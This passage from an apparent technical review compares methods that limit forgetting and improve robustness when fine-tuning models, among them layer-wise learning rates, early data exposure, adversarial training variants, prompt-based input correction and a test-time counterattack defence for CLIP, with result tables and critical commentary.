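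Another way to limit the changes is to give each layer its own learning rate. Plantinga and colleagues gave the top layer of Whisper's encoder the highest rate and reduced it by a constant factor for each layer below. The results are word error rates (%) after fine-tuning on the conversations.

| Learning rates | Conversations | LibriSpeech, easier | LibriSpeech, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
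| Same rate in every layer | 14.4 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| Each layer at 0.9 times the one above | 12.4 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Each layer at 0.8 times the one above | 13.2 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

Lower learning rates in the lower layers reduced forgetting and improved accuracy on the new recordings. The original rate was evidently too high for much of the network and did harm without helping the model learn.

None of these trials measured how much robustness a developer gives up by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model. Li and colleagues compared seven fine-tuning strategies and measured accuracy under attack, but only after training on clean images. A direct test would fine-tune on noisy or attacked inputs at several ranks and compare the clean and robust accuracy at each rank with that of full fine-tuning.

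### Early exposure to the data to be retained

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tried to prevent forgetting by changing the pretraining data. They trained language models in three stages. The first stage, pretraining, used general web text. The second taught an ability they wanted the model to keep, such as predicting text about music, and the third used other data, such as text about chemistry. For some models, they also included part of the second-stage data in pretraining.

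In one experiment, the second stage continued until the models stopped improving. All the models then predicted music text about equally well, however much of it they had seen in pretraining. A difference appeared only after the chemistry stage, when the models that had seen more music text in pretraining predicted it better.

The models with early exposure had seen more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw the music data exactly once. Moving more of that data into pretraining made the models worse at music text before the chemistry stage but better after it. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division lies between the two extremes. But they also report that retention improved consistently as the share in pretraining rose, so an intermediate division is best only if a developer also values performance before the chemistry stage.

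Their theory uses a two-layer linear network, where each feature's strength is a product $w_1w_2$. The gradient for $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2$ and vice versa, so if both are zero, training can't change either. Without early exposure, the features specific to music stay at zero, so the second stage has to adapt features that other tasks also use, and the chemistry stage then overwrites them. With early exposure, the music features develop in pretraining, and the chemistry stage doesn't change them because its data don't activate them.

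This last step may not hold in robustness fine-tuning. Noisy text about music still activates the music features, so training on it can change them. The theory applies better to abilities outside the fine-tuning domain, though noise might also affect features that many domains share.

Feng and colleagues ran their main experiments on models with 135 million parameters and found a similar pattern with 1 billion. They measured loss instead of task accuracy, and the third stage was always ordinary fine-tuning. The method adds little compute to pretraining, but only a developer who controls pretraining can use it. Replaying 1% of general text in the second stage further improved retention in the smaller models but helped less in the larger ones.

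### Changes to adversarial training

*Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, describes a way to reduce the accuracy lost in adversarial training without the extra unlabelled data that robust self-training needs. The method builds on an experiment with training images close to the decision boundary, which the model classifies correctly but can misclassify under an attack at a tenth of the usual strength. Weakening the attack on these images hardly affected robust accuracy, and a suitable strength raised clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images made the model much less robust.

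A likely reason is that the model can't protect images so close to the boundary against a full-strength attack anyway. Training on such attacks then complicates the boundary and lowers clean accuracy for little benefit. The new method therefore uses weaker attacks on these images.

It also adds a penalty. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two altered versions of a training image, such as different crops, and $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ their attacked versions. For a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the penalty encourages the model's output $f$ to satisfy

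$$f\big(\lambda x_1'+(1-\lambda)x_2'\big)\approx\lambda f(x_1)+(1-\lambda)f(x_2)$$

The output should therefore change gradually as one attacked image blends into the other. The model's output may differ between versions of an image as long as the final label stays the same.

The table compares the basic version of the method with standard adversarial training on a ResNet-18 network. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack.

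| Dataset | Clean, standard (%) | Clean, new method (%) | Robust, standard (%) | Robust, new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 46.7 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 46.3 | 46.8 | 17.1 | 17.9 |

The new method raised both clean and robust accuracy on every dataset, so standard adversarial training had lost some clean accuracy unnecessarily. But the gains were small, and an older method that rewards consistent outputs had the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and was only 0.3 points less robust. On the larger WideResNet, the new method didn't raise clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. These comparisons include no ordinarily trained model, but the ResNet-18 that Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached about 93%, which suggests that most of the gap in clean accuracy remains.

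The paper also compares its strongest version with weight averaging along a single adversarial training run, which combines checkpoints from that run rather than the original and fine-tuned models. On CIFAR-10, weight averaging gave 83.5% clean and 49.9% robust accuracy, while the new method gave 82.8% and 51.7%. The new method has a higher mean of the two scores because it gained 1.8 points in robust accuracy and lost 0.7 points in clean accuracy.

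The method must attack two versions of each training image, which adds to the already heavy computation of adversarial training. The experiments don't include fine-tuning of pretrained models, so they measure the trade-off between accuracy and robustness but not forgetting.

An older idea is to keep separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images. Many image networks rescale each feature using its average and spread over the training images. If a feature averages −1 on clean images and 1 on attacked ones, the shared average of 0 is wrong for both. Separate statistics let the network rescale each group correctly while sharing its other parameters. But once the classifier is deployed, it has to choose between the two sets without any indication of whether an image has been attacked. Always using the clean statistics may lose much of the robustness gained in training, while always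 using the attacked-image statistics may reduce clean accuracy.

### Noise and consistency in language-model fine-tuning

*Learning from the Undesirable* (Nam, Kim and Jeong, 2025) also encourages consistency, but in ordinary fine-tuning of language models. The method temporarily changes the model in the direction that makes its answers worse, then penalises differences between its internal features before and after the change. The researchers fine-tuned four models on school math problems and tested them on 11 tasks.

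For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on mathematics was 54.2% with the penalty and 51.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. On reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 66.1% to 65.1%, and the penalty recovered about half of that loss, bringing it to 65.6%. The method also reportedly makes performance vary much less with the wording of the prompt.

Their comparison includes NEFTune, which adds random noise to the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. NEFTune raised average accuracy on mathematics in all four models, by 0.2 to 2.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. No other category fell by more than 0.3 points. This agrees with the earlier finding that mild noise during instruction tuning reduces clean accuracy only slightly. But this noise is very different from typos, and these scores don't measure how well the models handle altered text.

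### Correcting text before the model answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and repair the input. This prevents forgetting, but accuracy on clean inputs may still fall if the repair alters them.

Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, used this approach for altered math questions. A language model first corrects the question, following instructions derived from pairs of altered and original questions. It then answers the corrected question using a second set of instructions. The table gives average accuracy on six tests. Step-by-step prompting shows the model worked examples with the reasoning written out.

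| Alteration | Standard prompt (%) | Step-by-step prompt (%) | Correction first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or shuffled letters | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Similar-looking characters | 76.0 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Words out of order | 78.4 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| Words that sound alike | 72.2 | 79.0 | 81.7 |
| Irrelevant information added | 58.9 | 58.4 | 74.0 |

Correction gained 15.6 points over step-by-step prompting for irrelevant information and 0.3 to 2.7 points for the other alterations. Mu and colleagues measure the remaining loss against the standard prompt's score of 84.3% on clean questions. A better prompt might raise that score too, so this comparison probably understates the loss.

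The method requires at least one extra model call per question. It can also introduce errors, for example by "correcting" an unusual name in a clean question. Mu and colleagues mention GPT-4o as a possible corrector. If GPT-4o is stronger than the answering model, some of the gain may come from GPT-4o's greater ability.

### Countering image attacks at test time

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, describe a defence for CLIP that alters each image before classification. It computes a small change that moves the image's features as far as possible from where an attack may have left them:

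$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le 4/255}\big\|f(x'+\delta)-f(x')\big\|$$

Here $x'$ is the image the classifier receives, $f$ computes its features and $\delta$ is the change made by the defence. The defence doesn't have access to the correct label, so it can't optimise directly for the right features. An earlier version, TTC, followed only the gradient. The new version, DOC, adds random movement at right angles to the gradient and keeps part of the previous step's direction, so it searches a wider range of changes.

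The defence is meant to leave clean images mostly alone, so it sets its strength by adding random noise to the image several times and measuring how much the features change direction. However, the paper's formula makes the defence act most strongly when the direction changes least, which contradicts the text's description of a large change as a sign of an attack.

The table gives averages over 16 datasets, with attacks of up to 4/255. Jiang and colleagues trained the three adversarially fine-tuned models on Tiny ImageNet with the same limit.

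| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.5 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA | 35.6 | 10.2 |
| PMG-AFT | 37.6 | 11.0 |
| FARE | 46.2 | 3.8 |
| TTC | 55.6 | 21.2 |
| DOC | 58.3 | 31.0 |

DOC lost only 3.3 points of clean accuracy on average, but it lost 17.8 points on ImageNet and 13.3 on pets, and gained 10.4 on satellite images. In a separate test with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 25.9%.

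The comparison with adversarial fine-tuning probably favours DOC, because Tiny ImageNet is a narrow training set and earlier comparisons suggested that such data can cause much of a fine-tuned model's loss of accuracy on other datasets.

The difference in attacks weakens the comparison even more. Jiang and colleagues define an attacker who maximises the classifier's loss without accounting for the later correction. An attacker who knows about the defence could choose a change that still works after the correction, and they warn that test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them. The 31.0% is therefore evidence of protection against an attacker who ignores the defence, whereas the fine-tuned models' scores come from attacks aimed at the whole system.

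DOC needs no training, but it adds computation to every classification. It takes four gradient steps per image, each of which runs the image encoder forward once and then backward to compute the gradient. If the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, each step takes about as much as three ordinary runs, so the four steps and the final classification together take about 13 times the usual amount. The random-noise checks add further computation.

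Jiang and colleagues also applied DOC to adversarially fine-tuned models, with attacks limited to 1/255. It raised the models' robust accuracy by about 4–5%, depending on the fine-tuning method. They suggest that adversarial fine-tuning makes features less sensitive to small changes, which limits the counterattack's effect.
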